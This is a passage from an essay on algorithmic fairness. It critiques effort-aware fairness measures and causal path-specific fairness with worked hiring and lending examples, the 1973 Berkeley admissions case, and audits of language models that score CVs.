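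Places are limited, so the cut-off also rises when other applicants improve. In the simulations Bell and colleagues use, an applicant can do exactly what the algorithm recommended and still be rejected. On the institutional view of desert, the school then owes her a place, unless it made clear beforehand that the recommendation was not a promise.

Bell and colleagues treat the rise in a person's score between rounds as her effort. For everyone who eventually succeeds, they add up this effort and count the rounds she waited, then compare the averages for advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Dawn would be missing from both averages because she never got in. Their findings did not change when they included the effort of people who never succeeded, but that was in a simulation where they had set the distribution of effort themselves. They also propose a selection rule that rewards effort, and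 this rule reduced the differences between the simulated groups.

### Progress already made

Measures of recourse look forward from a rejection. In Roemer's terms, they start the competition at that point, so they are of little help to Tom. His CV is the same as Ruth's, so he needs the same number of points to get an offer. A rank-based measure could count those points as more effort for him, but it would still ignore his night shifts.

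Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, call this the "identical CVs" problem. They add that recourse changes whenever a bank changes its model, whereas the effort someone has already made should depend only on that person's history. Their own definition comes from philosophers who understand effort as a force exerted against resistance. They turn it into a formula by analogy with Newton's second law:

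effort = inertia × acceleration

*Inertia* stands for whatever has held a person back through no choice of her own, such as childhood poverty. *Acceleration* is how quickly the rate of change in a relevant feature, such as income, is rising or falling.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate acceleration with someone who earns $60,000, then $90,000, then $100,000. Her annual income rises by $30,000 and then by $10,000, so its growth slows by $20,000, and calculating acceleration from annual income would give her negative effort. To avoid this, they use cumulative income, which is $60,000, $150,000 and $250,000. It grows by $90,000 and then by $100,000, an acceleration of $10,000. In effect, they measure how much annual income has risen.

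But this answer leaves out the $30,000 rise, because the running total starts at the first year's income and so the calculation never compares the first year with the second. The result would also be $10,000 for someone whose income fell from $60,000 to $30,000 and then recovered to $40,000. If the total started from zero, the average acceleration would be $20,000 for the first person and −$10,000 for the second, which is much closer to what the example is meant to show.

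A more basic problem with the analogy is that people have to make an effort to stay where they are. Nguyen and colleagues assume no friction, and without friction an object needs no force to keep moving at a steady speed. A single father who keeps the same salary while his mother is dying may be working harder than he ever has, but his acceleration is zero, and the formula counts his effort only if his income rises.

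### What people look at when they judge fairness

Nguyen and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to find out whether people care about trajectories. They recruited 149 American residents with at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned each to see either defendants' arrests or households' incomes over four years. For each pair of defendants or households, participants rated how much the two differed in trajectory, in total, and overall. They then gave each one the score they thought fair for the risk of committing a violent crime (defendants) or failing to pay a credit card balance (households).

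| | Correlation with trajectory | Correlation with total |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests: overall difference | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Arrests: difference in fair risk scores | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Incomes: overall difference | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Incomes: difference in fair risk scores | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Trajectories mattered more than totals in every comparison, and each difference was statistically significant. When participants set fair risk scores, they gave totals more weight for arrests than for incomes.

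This is good evidence that people notice trends, but weaker evidence that they reward effort. A participant who gives a lower risk score to a defendant with falling arrests may think he deserves credit for reforming, or may just expect the trend to continue. One participant wrote that the end of the graph matters as well as the trajectory, because that is when a bank would decide, which sounds more like prediction than praise. Trajectory and total together also explained only 15 to 20 percent of the variation in the gaps between fair risk scores.

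The experiment did not test inertia, since participants saw no information about anyone's childhood. It therefore supports only one half of the formula. (Other experiments have examined whether people make allowance for effort that circumstances shaped.)

### When income falls

Multiplying the change in income by inertia gives a disadvantaged person more credit when income rises, but it also treats a fall in income as a greater failure of effort. Suppose two people's annual incomes each drop by $10,000, and the disadvantaged person has an inertia of 1 while the advantaged person has an inertia of 0.33. In units of $10,000, the plain product is −1 for the disadvantaged person and −0.33 for the advantaged one.

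Nguyen and colleagues saw this problem. Before multiplying, they pass acceleration through a *sigmoid*, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

*E* = *m* · *σ*(*A*), where *σ*(*A*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*A*))

Here *m* is inertia and *A* is average acceleration. For arrests, where a fall is good, they use 1 − *σ*(*A*) instead.

| Average yearly change in income | Plain product, *m* = 1 | Plain product, *m* = 0.33 | With sigmoid, *m* = 1 | With sigmoid, *m* = 0.33 |
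|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$10,000 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| −$10,000 | −1 | −0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The disadvantaged person now gets more credit than the advantaged person for the same change in income, as intended. But the sigmoid never exceeds 1, so nobody's effort score can exceed their inertia. The advantaged person's score stays below 0.33 however fast his income rises, while the disadvantaged person scores 0.50 if her income doesn't change at all. She would still score above 0.33 if her income fell by $6,000 a year.

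Few people would say that growing up poor should outweigh anything an advantaged person could do, though some may think it deserves a lot of credit. An auditor could avoid the cap by ranking changes in income among people from similar backgrounds, as Roemer would. A fall in income would then count as high effort only if most people from the same background had done worse.

### Auditing a model for effort

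Nguyen and colleagues build two fairness criteria on their measure. The group criterion is

*Ŷ* ⊥ *G* | *E*

which means that among people with equal effort *E*, the prediction *Ŷ* must not depend on group membership *G*. The individual criterion limits how differently a model may treat any two people. The gap between their predicted risks must be no larger than

*d* = √(*α*(*Eᵢ* − *Eⱼ*)² + (1 − *α*)(*Sᵢ* − *Sⱼ*)²)

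where *S* is a person's total income or arrests, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *α* is the weight on effort. If two households have the same total income but efforts of 0.6 and 0.2, and *α* is 0.5, their predicted risks may differ by up to 0.28.

Neither criterion requires a model to reward effort. The individual criterion only permits a difference in scores, so a model that gave everybody the same risk score would satisfy it. The group criterion even allows a model to penalise people for trying harder, as long as it does so equally in every group. An accounting firm could meet both criteria and still give Ruth and Tom the same score.

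Nguyen and colleagues applied the criteria to models trained on Maryland court records and to others trained on a Federal Reserve survey of household finances. The survey models predicted whether a household had carried an unpaid credit card balance in the past year, which isn't quite the same as missing a payment. On the individual criterion, where 1 is perfect, a random forest scored 0.91, logistic regression 0.88 and XGBoost 0.80. For the court records, all three models scored between 0.93 and 0.95. These scores are hard to interpret, because making everyone's predictions more alike can by itself raise a model's score.

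The random forest gave men and women nearly equal average risks overall, with a ratio of 0.99. But when Nguyen and colleagues audited households in bands of similar effort, the random forest was among the least equal models for the sexes in the bands from 0.4 to 0.6, which an ordinary audit would have missed. They suggest that a lender who cares about equality between the sexes might prefer XGBoost.

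That advice depends on how Nguyen and colleagues measured inertia. Neither dataset records childhood poverty, so they used race, which they call an imperfect proxy, and based each group's inertia on American child poverty rates in 2012. These ranged from 13 percent for white children to 39 percent for black children, and dividing each rate by 39 gives an inertia of 0.33 for white people and 1 for black people. A white woman who grew up poor therefore gets a third of the inertia of a black woman who grew up rich.

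Because of the cap, no white or Asian household can have an effort above 0.36, so the warning about the random forest concerns only households from other racial groups. The band from 0.2 to 0.3 also groups the white households whose incomes rose by roughly $4,000 to $22,000 a year with the black households whose incomes fell by roughly $8,500 to $14,000 a year. A model that gave both groups the same risk would pass, but it is hard to see why a lender should regard them as equally deserving.

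### Luck that looks like effort

Even a better formula would have to account for why records change. With four years of data, the average acceleration is half the difference between the fourth year's income and the second's. The household survey covered 2019 to 2022, so the audit in effect compared 2020 with 2022. A waiter who lost his job in the pandemic and got it back when restaurants reopened would appear to have made much more effort than a nurse with the same inertia who worked throughout on a steady salary.

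Dworkin would call the reopening brute luck, since the waiter did nothing to bring it about. If the waiter had instead retrained for an industry he expected to grow, his rise in pay would partly reflect a choice. An income history can't distinguish these cases, or show whether a household's income rose because someone got a promotion or because a partner moved in. One participant in the experiment raised a similar doubt about a falling income, suggesting the person might have retired or lost a job.

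Arrest histories are no easier to interpret. Gohar and colleagues describe research showing that extra policing in an area produces more recorded incidents there, which then attract more police. A man whose street loses its patrols may have fewer arrests without changing his behaviour, and a man in prison has little chance of being arrested. The formula would treat both men as having improved. It would also give more credit to a man whose arrests fell from four a year to none than to an equally disadvantaged neighbour who was never arrested.

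Measures of recourse don't have this problem, because they estimate a future change instead of interpreting a past one. But luck will affect who achieves that change. If a bank tells two borrowers to earn $5,000 more, and one works for a firm that is about to close, that borrower has a worse chance of reaching the threshold, even though both are the same distance from it.

### Gaming the measure

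Once applicants know how a firm measures effort, some will find ways to score higher without making more effort. Guldogan and colleagues try to exclude such changes by sorting features into three kinds. A student's grades are *improvable*, because raising them makes her better qualified. Her marital status is *manipulable*, because she can change it without becoming a better student. Her age is *immutable*, because she can't change it. Only changes to improvable features count towards the effort budget.

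This excludes manipulation from the audit, but people can still manipulate the model. If an admissions score goes up when applicants are married, they have a reason to marry whether or not the auditor counts marriage. People can also abuse improvable features, as when a student raises her average by choosing easier courses. Heidari and colleagues leave untruthful responses to separate research on *strategic classification*, in which computer scientists design models that are hard to manipulate.

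Measures of past progress give people a different incentive, to look worse at the start. Suppose a self-employed consultant with an inertia of 1 earns $80,000 in each of four years. Her effort under the formula is 0.50. If she delays $20,000 of invoices from the second year to the fourth, her recorded incomes become $80,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. Her total income is the same, but her effort rises to 0.88. A warehouse worker on a fixed wage can't do this, so the people best able to game the measure are likely to be those with control over their hours and money for an accountant. A bank could reduce the incentive by giving more weight to total income, but that would also give less credit to people who really had made a lot of progress.

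### People without a history

A measure of progress also needs several years of records for everyone. When Nguyen and colleagues linked the household survey across four years, only 704 households had complete data. If struggling households were more likely to drop out, the audit would have missed many of the people it was meant to protect.

The gap is worse for new applicants. Ruth and Tom have just left university, so they have no career history to plot. The firm could use their grades, but these are identical, so Tom would get more credit only because of his inertia. The firm would be adding points for a poor background and treating the result as a measure of effort.

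Filling the gaps with zeros would be worse than leaving them. An immigrant with no recorded American income in the second year and $50,000 in the fourth would get one of the highest effort scores for her background, even if she had been earning the same amount abroad. A woman who stopped work to look after her father would get one of the lowest. The firm could ask applicants what happened in the missing years, but it would then be asking about illness, prison and family trouble, which is the kind of judgment Anderson considers intrusive and demeaning.

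## Causal pathways and the choice of resolving variables

To measure effort from people's histories, a selector needs facts that it often doesn't have and perhaps shouldn't ask for. Some researchers instead trace how group membership affects a person's score, and then decide which of those effects a fair selector may allow.

### Causal diagrams

Suppose a firm fits a hiring score to its managers' past ratings of applicants. Let *A* be 1 for members of a minority group and 0 for everyone else. Membership lowers an applicant's experience, *X*, by two years and her postcode score, *Z* (a measure of how affluent her area is), by 4 points. The managers also marked members down for no recorded reason, and the model has learned to do the same:

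- *X* = 9 − 2*A* + *U*ₓ
- *Z* = 16 − 4*A* + *U*_z
- score = 2*X* + *Z* − 3*A*

*U*ₓ and *U*_z stand for everything else that affects a person's experience and address. A *causal diagram* shows the same assumptions as arrows from each cause to each thing it directly affects. Here group membership reaches the score directly (*A* → score), through experience (*A* → *X* → score) and through the postcode (*A* → *Z* → score). Experience and postcode are *mediators* because they carry part of the effect.

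An arrow represents a causal effect, not just a correlation. Older applicants may have both more experience and better addresses, so the two would be correlated in the firm's data even if address had no effect on experience. To find out whether it does, one would have to change people's addresses and see whether their experience changed. Such a change is an *intervention*. In the equations, it means replacing the formula for a variable with a fixed value and leaving the other formulas unchanged.

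A *counterfactual* applies an intervention to a particular person. Nina belongs to the minority group and has nine years' experience and a postcode score of 14, so the firm gives her 18 + 14 − 3 = 29. To work out what she would have scored outside the group, one first finds her background values from her record. She has two years more experience than is usual for her group and 2 points more for her postcode, so both values are 2. One then sets *A* to 0 and reruns the equations with these values, which gives her 11 years' experience, a postcode score of 18 and a total of 40.

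Being in the group therefore lowers her score by 11 points. Of these, 3 points come directly from membership, 4 through experience (two years at 2 points each) and 4 through the postcode.

### Blocking every path

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, would object to all 11 points. They call a prediction *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group:

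P(*Ŷ*(*a*, *U*) = *y* | *w*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′, *U*) = *y* | *w*, *a*)

Here *w* is everything else on the person's record, *a* is her actual group and *a*′ is any other group. The simplest way to meet the condition is to predict only from variables that group membership doesn't cause. In the hiring example, only the background values qualify. Nina's are both 2, so she gets 6 points more than an average applicant from any group.

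Deleting the protected attribute from the data doesn't remove its influence and can make decisions less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer considers only the car's colour, it overcharges them. If its model also includes each driver's race, it can subtract the part of the preference associated with race and use the rest as evidence of aggression.

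The researchers tried a similar subtraction on records of 21,790 American law students. They estimated how race and sex affected entrance test scores and earlier grades, and then predicted each student's first-year marks from how much better or worse she had done than expected for her race and sex. This made the predictions slightly less accurate.

This comes close to Roemer's within-type rank. If race and sex are the only circumstances, and results are equally spread out in every type, sorting students of different types by what is left over puts them in the same order as sorting by rank. Like the rank, it doesn't adjust for circumstances that are missing from the data, so a white student whose parents paid for a tutor keeps the benefit.

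Kusner and colleagues recognize part of this problem. Their definition would let a model use the race of an applicant's mother, because the applicant's own race doesn't cause it. They reply that the fault would be in the list of protected attributes, which should include the mother's race too. A later paper, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), links causal fairness to luck egalitarianism, a view that would require a much longer list than race and sex.

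### Resolving variables and proxies

Many people would say the firm may prefer experienced applicants, even if one group has less experience than another. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) allows for this view by calling a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows *unresolved discrimination* if any path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

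If the firm treats experience as a resolving variable, the path through experience is acceptable, but the direct path and the path through the postcode are not. If it treats no variable as resolving, no path is acceptable, and the criterion becomes a causal version of demographic parity. If the only resolving variable is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, the criterion becomes a causal version of equalized odds.

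Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, since every path is suspect until somebody justifies it. Under their benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a *proxy*, a variable that is closely tied to the protected attribute and that we think should not affect the decision. A name is a proxy, and a postcode often is too. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) also calls a proxy a "redlining variable", and explains that using one has almost the same impact as using the protected attribute itself.

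The sceptical and benevolent viewpoints may lead to the same result if a firm has classified every variable, but they differ on variables that nobody has considered. If the firm adds the length of gaps in applicants' CVs to its score without ever discussing whether that is fair, a sceptic will block the path through the gaps, while a benevolent selector will leave it open.

Proxies are easier to intervene on than protected attributes. An employer can change the name on a CV and see whether the score changes, but it is hard to say what it would mean to intervene on someone's race. Kusner and colleagues think race can still be a cause, as shorthand for many more specific events.

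Nobody can tell from the data alone which variables are resolving. Even after someone has decided, the data often isn't enough to tell whether a score is free of unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues take two scenarios from Moritz Hardt and co-authors that produce exactly the same data, and reinterpret them as two different causal diagrams. With the same variable labelled as resolving, the most accurate score has unresolved discrimination under only one of the diagrams. So the firm needs a causal account as well as a moral view, and people can disagree about either.

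### Judging one path at a time

A single variable can lie on both acceptable and unacceptable paths. Loftus and colleagues imagine a university where sex affects which department people apply to, and both sex and department affect whether they get funding. Someone might accept that women receive less funding because they choose poorer departments, but not that they receive less than men in the same department. Labelling funding as resolving would treat both effects alike, and so would not labelling it.

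Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, therefore define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along particular paths. To measure such an effect, one has to imagine the attribute taking different values on different paths. The basic tool is the *nested counterfactual*

*Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))

where *M* is a mediator. In words, it asks what the outcome would be if a person belonged to group *a*, but the mediator had the value it would have had if she belonged to group *a*′. For Nina, *Y*(1, *M*(0)) is the score the firm would give her as a member of the minority if she had the experience and address she would have had outside it. That is 22 + 18 − 3 = 37. Outside the group altogether she would score 40, so the direct effect is −3.

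*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a general procedure that runs the equations twice. Suppose the firm treats only experience as resolving. In the first run, *A* is 0 throughout, and Nina has 11 years' experience, a postcode score of 18 and a total of 40. In the second run, *A* is 1, but the change travels only along the unfair paths. Her postcode score falls to 14 and she loses the 3 points that group members lose directly, while her experience stays at 11 years. Her total is 22 + 14 − 3 = 33, so the unfair effect is −7.

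Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. Under their definition, a decision is fair to Nina if it would have been the same had her group been different along the unfair paths only. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this is ordinary counterfactual fairness if every path is unfair. Nabi and Shpitser limit the *average* effect instead. A score could meet that limit while taking 5 points from half the group and giving 5 to the other half.

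Nina's rival, Paul, is outside the minority group. He also has nine years' experience, and his postcode score is 16, so he scores 34. The table shows what happens when the firm removes the unfair effect from Nina's score of 29.

| Resolving variables | Unfair effect | Nina's corrected score | Paul's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11 | 40 | 34 |
| Experience | −7 | 36 | 34 |
| Experience and postcode | −3 | 32 | 34 |

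Nina gets the job unless the firm classifies the postcode as a resolving variable. The managers' ratings, the equations and the two CVs are the same in every row of the table.

### Removing an unfair effect

*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes that leaving the protected attribute out of the model removes its direct effect completely. But refitting the model may shift some of that effect onto other variables. Suppose half of all applicants belong to the minority, and that experience and postcode scores have standard deviations of 1 and 2 within each group. If the firm refits its model without *A*, the weight on experience rises from 2 to 2.5 and the weight on postcode from 1 to 1.25, because both help predict group membership. Membership then lowers an applicant's score by 10 points through these two mediators, compared with 8 in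 the original model.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, rule this out by requiring permitted paths to have the same effect as before. The firm could meet this requirement by keeping the original weights and deleting the last term, which would leave a gap of 8.

More general methods work either during training or when the model makes a prediction. Nabi and Shpitser's method changes the training. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) describes it as a search for a "fair world", the data distribution closest to the real one in which each unfair path effect lies within chosen limits, usually zero. The model then learns from that world. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, instead add a penalty for the unfair effect to the model's error and adjust the penalty's weight until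 the effect disappears.

*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains that a fair world poses a difficulty because new applicants come from the unfair one. Nina's postcode score already contains the effect the firm wants to remove. Nabi and Shpitser deal with this by averaging over such variables. If only experience is resolving, the firm would ignore where Nina and Paul live, and they would tie because each has nine years of experience. If no variable is resolving, every applicant in this example would get the same score.

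Chiappa and Gillam object that averaging discards useful information, and instead correct the variables when making a prediction. They would add 4 to Nina's postcode score, drop the direct penalty and leave her experience unchanged, which gives her the 36 in the table. If her address had also affected some later variable, they would recalculate that variable from the corrected address.

Chiappa and Gillam's method predicts the managers' ratings better, but it isn't obviously fairer. Nina scores 2 points higher than Paul because she lives in a better area than most of her group. Chiappa and Gillam treat that information as fair to use because group membership didn't cause it. That doesn't give the firm a reason to reward her for where she lives, since her parents may have bought the house.

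Any correction of this kind requires the firm to know who belongs to the group. Kilbertus and colleagues show why with a case in which a resolving variable and the protected attribute both affect another feature. A model that takes the attribute as an input can subtract its influence on that feature, but without that input the model may have to discard the feature, including the acceptable part that came from the resolving variable.

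### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known dispute about a resolving variable concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Loftus and colleagues report that the university admitted 44.3 percent of the men who applied for autumn 1973 and 34.6 percent of the women. Yet individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate, and more of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

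In a made-up example, one department admits 60 percent of its applicants and another admits 20 percent, whatever their sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first and 20 to the second, 52 get in. If 100 women apply in the opposite proportions, 28 get in. The direct effect of sex is zero, and the whole gap of 24 percentage points comes through the choice of department. The unfair effect is therefore zero if that choice is a resolving variable and 24 points if it isn't.

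Chiappa and Gillam say that the effect through department choice is not unfair. Kusner and colleagues agree, provided that we interpret the choice as one under the applicant's control, and appeal to free will. But the statistician Peter Bickel and his co-authors, who analysed the Berkeley figures in 1975, wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues quote this remark and add that the applicants had no control over the gender norms they grew up with or the shortage of role models. They still expect many analysts to accept the choice as free, and call it a judgement call. (The same four researchers wrote both papers.)

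The tests of responsibility give different results here, as they do elsewhere. A woman who has wanted to study literature since she was 12 identifies with that ambition, so Dworkin would probably hold her responsible for it. Cohen would ask how genuine her choice was, and might ask whether anyone had ever encouraged her to consider physics.

Even if every woman chose freely, her choice doesn't explain why the department was hard to get into, which also depends on how many places the university pays for. Someone who calls the department a resolving variable accepts both the arrow from sex to department and the arrow from department to rejection. Applicants may be responsible for the first, but it is hard to see how they could be responsible for the second.

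It doesn't follow that the literature professors should have admitted women with weaker applications, since that would have taken places from men who faced the same odds. So the choice of department seems a reasonable resolving variable for judging the admissions committees, but a poor one for judging a university that decides how many places each field gets.

### Accepting a path without giving credit

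As the professors' case suggests, one can accept a path without thinking that anybody deserves its results. Kilbertus and colleagues define a resolving variable as one whose dependence on the protected attribute we accept, and they leave the reason open. The firm might accept experience as a resolving variable because it believes that people who have worked longer deserve an advantage, or because the job requires experience, since experienced employees make fewer mistakes.

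Nabi and colleagues give the example of a child-protection hotline, whose staff decide which families a caseworker should visit. They say it would clearly be wrong for race to affect the decision directly, but it may be acceptable for race to affect it through behaviour that predicts abuse. Desert plays no part in this example, because a child in danger needs the visit whatever caused the danger and does not earn it through effort.

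In lending, the two reasons for calling a variable resolving can conflict. Kusner and colleagues describe a borrower who is more likely to default because a prejudiced employer refused to hire her. A bank that calls employment a resolving variable can truthfully say that people without jobs find it harder to repay, but not that she is responsible for having no job.

A selector who calls a variable resolving therefore accepts every way the protected attribute affects that variable. If the minority group has two years' less experience because other firms turned its members away, a hiring firm that treats experience as resolving accepts the results of that discrimination. The firm could draw a more detailed diagram, with earlier rejections as a separate mediator, and accept only the part of the gap that didn't pass through them, but it would need to know who had been rejected and why.

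The label also places no limit on how much the variable may count. Suppose the firm raised the weight on experience from 2 to 10. The path through experience would then cost group members 20 points instead of 4, but the unfair effect would still be −7, because that path is acceptable by definition. A firm that defends the path by pointing to the needs of the job ought to defend the weight in the same way. If employees stop improving after five years, the job gives it no reason to prefer someone with nine years to someone with seven. (Plečko and Bareinboim connect this defence with the legal idea of business necessity.)

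To show that group members deserve to lose 4 points through experience, the firm would need different evidence. It would have to explain why they have less experience, and it can't learn that from staff appraisals. Roemer would probably not accept the loss even if he classed experience as effort, because he would compare Nina's nine years with the seven that are usual in her group. A firm that treats experience as a resolving variable compares her nine years with Paul's nine and counts them as equal.

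The choice of reason also affects what the firm can say to the people it rejects. If it turns down an applicant because the job needs more experience than she has, she may still have a claim to training, or a complaint against the employers who wouldn't give her a start. The firm denies that she has any such claim if it says she deserves to lose. Tom's night shifts, by contrast, may well earn him credit, but they don't make him any better at accountancy, so a firm that counts them in his favour has to argue that he deserves the advantage.

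## What happens when path-specific fairness is applied

Whether Nina got the job depended on made-up equations. For a real screening system, an auditor has to estimate how much each path contributes to a gap. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) does this for language models that score CVs.

Many earlier audits put different names on the same CV and compared the scores. This shows whether a model reacts to a name, but it breaks the usual links between sex, education and experience, so it can't show how much of a gap comes from qualifications. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 CVs in five occupations from American population statistics. They took each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education from census survey records, estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey, and drew names according to how common they are among people of that sex, age and race.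 Four language models scored the CVs as text, from 0 to 100, for job suitability. Four models that accept pictures scored them as images, with and without a photograph. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers count education and experience as job-relevant qualifications, and names and addresses as demographic proxies. The direct effect is whatever passes through neither. In the table, a positive number means the path favours men. The last two columns show the sum of the paths a selector would regard as unfair.

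| Job and model | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications | Unfair effect, no path accepted | Unfair effect, qualifications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −1.46 | +2.76 | +1.19 | −1.57 |
| Accountants, Llama 3.1 | +3.37 | −3.05 | +2.02 | +2.34 | +0.32 |
| Construction labourers, GPT-4o mini | +0.04 | −0.68 | −0.60 | −1.23 | −0.64 |

For software developers, the scores are unfair to women if the selector accepts no path, but unfair to men if the selector accepts the path through qualifications. For accountants, accepting that path removes most of the unfairness. Yu and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they give no margin of error for the sums in the last column, so the 0.32 may not differ from zero.

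### Splitting the effect between paths

Qualifications and proxies may affect each other, so the size of each path can depend on which one the auditor changes first. Suppose a typical woman's CV scores 60. It would score 64 with a typical man's qualifications, 62 with a man's name and address, and 70 with both. Qualifications add 4 points if they change first and 8 if they change second. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which gives 6 points to qualifications and 4 to proxies.

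Averaging is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't morally neutral. The model in this example gives 4 extra points for good qualifications when they appear under a man's name and address. Averaging assigns half of those points to the acceptable path, although many people would call all of them discrimination.

The audit covered 120 combinations of job, model, CV format and protected attribute (sex or race). Qualifications and proxies both had statistically significant effects in 53 of them. In six, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and left no significant total effect, so an auditor who compared only average scores would have missed them. A statistically significant effect can still be tiny, such as one direct effect of race of 0.03 points out of 100.

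Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. For example, when a model called InternVL scored construction labourers, the direct effect in favour of men rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points.

Among the 80 combinations without a photograph, 49 showed a direct effect even though the CVs never stated the applicant's sex or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred these from clues such as names, but such an inference should count as part of the proxy path. Since the models received only the CV, no direct effect should remain once the auditor has fully accounted for the CV's contents.

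A more likely source is how the researchers simplified the data for their estimates. They sorted first names into broad categories, states into four regions and education into three levels, one of which combines two-year and four-year degrees. If a model rates four-year degrees above two-year degrees, and more men than women in an occupation have four-year degrees, some of the effect of the degree will look like direct discrimination against women.

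### Removing some effects and keeping others

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) try to remove unfair effects as well as measure them. They imagine an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. The analyst asks a language model to write about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, employment and salary. The analyst doesn't want the woman's sex to affect her salary directly, but accepts an effect through education.

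The method fits a statistical model to population data and adjusts the data to remove the effects the analyst chooses. It then draws a record from the adjusted data and instructs the language model to write a story around it. The analyst can exempt a variable as a "business necessity", which has the same effect as calling it a resolving variable.

The researchers tested this on three American surveys and on an artificial population generated from equations they wrote. The effect they wanted to remove shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons. In the artificial population, women were 9.27 percentage points more likely than men to earn under $50,000. When the researchers removed all effects, the remaining gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero for all four language models. When they exempted education, an average gap of 4.15 points remained.

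The exemption probably doesn't explain the whole 4.15 points, even though only the list of exemptions differed between those two tests. When the researchers exempted education and tried to remove only the direct effect, 2.25 of its 6.65 points remained, although the exemption gave no reason to keep any of them. When they targeted the indirect effects instead, these rose from 6.96 points to 7.26, although the method should have removed the path that runs from sex through employment alone. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that their totals don't separate permitted effects from those the method failed to remove.

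The four language models gave similar results, but we can learn little about the models from this because they only turned finished records into stories. At least 98.7 percent of the assigned values could be recovered from the stories.

### When the data give only a range

Education is an easy variable to exempt here because sex affects nothing that comes before it in the diagram. Suppose the analyst exempts employment but not education, because she regards schooling as circumstance and work as effort. The analyst then accepts that less education may lower a woman's salary by keeping her out of full-time work, but not that it may lower her pay within the same kind of job. To keep one effect and remove the other, the analyst needs to know both the education this woman has and the education she would have had as a man, and no survey records both.

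Okanović and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring anyone who exempts a variable to also exempt each of its direct causes that the protected attribute affects. But the analyst would then have to exempt education, even though she thinks it shouldn't be exempt.

Without that condition, the data may give only *bounds*, a range within which the answer must lie. Suppose 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men have degrees, and the groups are otherwise alike. Then 60 of the women would have had degrees as men, but nobody can tell which ones. They could be the 40 who have degrees plus 20 others, or the 60 who have none. So between 20 and 60 of the women without degrees would have had one as men, and a larger survey wouldn't narrow that range.

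To get a single answer, Okanović and colleagues assume *rank preservation*, which means people keep their rank when the causes of a variable change. A woman at the 70th percentile for education among women would, as a man, have the education of someone at the 70th percentile among men. On this assumption, the 40 women with degrees would still have them, and 20 others would gain one.

Roemer also matches people by rank, but as a moral rule for giving credit. Rank preservation is a factual claim about what would have happened to a particular woman, and it can be false. If universities once admitted women mainly to train as teachers and nurses, a woman who wanted to be an engineer might have no degree. Had they all been men, she might have gone further in education than many of the women who do have one. Roemer could still give her credit for her rank among women without saying what she would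 have done as a man.

Nobody can observe the same person as both a man and a woman, so rank preservation is very hard to test. Someone who doubts that equal ranks mean equal effort has similar reasons to doubt rank preservation, and its use in a statistical method is not enough reason to accept it.

### Same data, different diagrams

The data may also fit more than one causal diagram. Belonging to the minority lowered Nina's experience by two years and her postcode score by 4 points. Suppose that, within each group, every extra year of experience goes with 2 more points for postcode. One explanation is that experienced people earn more and move to better areas. The two missing years would then account for the whole postcode gap. If experience is a resolving variable, that gap is acceptable, and only the direct penalty of 3 points is unfair. Nina's corrected score is then 32, so Paul gets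 the job with 34.

Another explanation is that rich parents help their children get both good jobs and good addresses. If parental wealth accounts for the link and is equally common in both groups, experience doesn't cause the postcode gap. The unfair effect is then 7 points, and Nina wins with 36. The firm can't use its own records to tell these explanations apart, because it has never asked about applicants' parents. Statisticians call an unrecorded common cause an *unobserved confounder*.

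Yu and colleagues have the advantage of knowing what is in the CVs, because they wrote them. But they drew their applicants from people already working in each occupation. If women need better qualifications than men to become software developers, the women in that job will be unusually well qualified, and comparing them with their male colleagues will misrepresent how sex affects qualifications. Okanović and colleagues use a language model to draft a diagram when their collection has no suitable one, and warn that an expert may need to correct it.

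### Admission by lottery

Even a selector who knew the right causal diagram might dislike the policy that follows from it. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* describes a simulated university with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a racial group with fewer educational opportunities, which lowers both their preparation and their test scores. The admissions committee sees only race and test score. It accepts that race can affect admission through preparation, but not through other ways that opportunities affect test scores, such as coaching. The best policy that meets this standard gives every applicant a 50 percent chance of admission, however well prepared they are.

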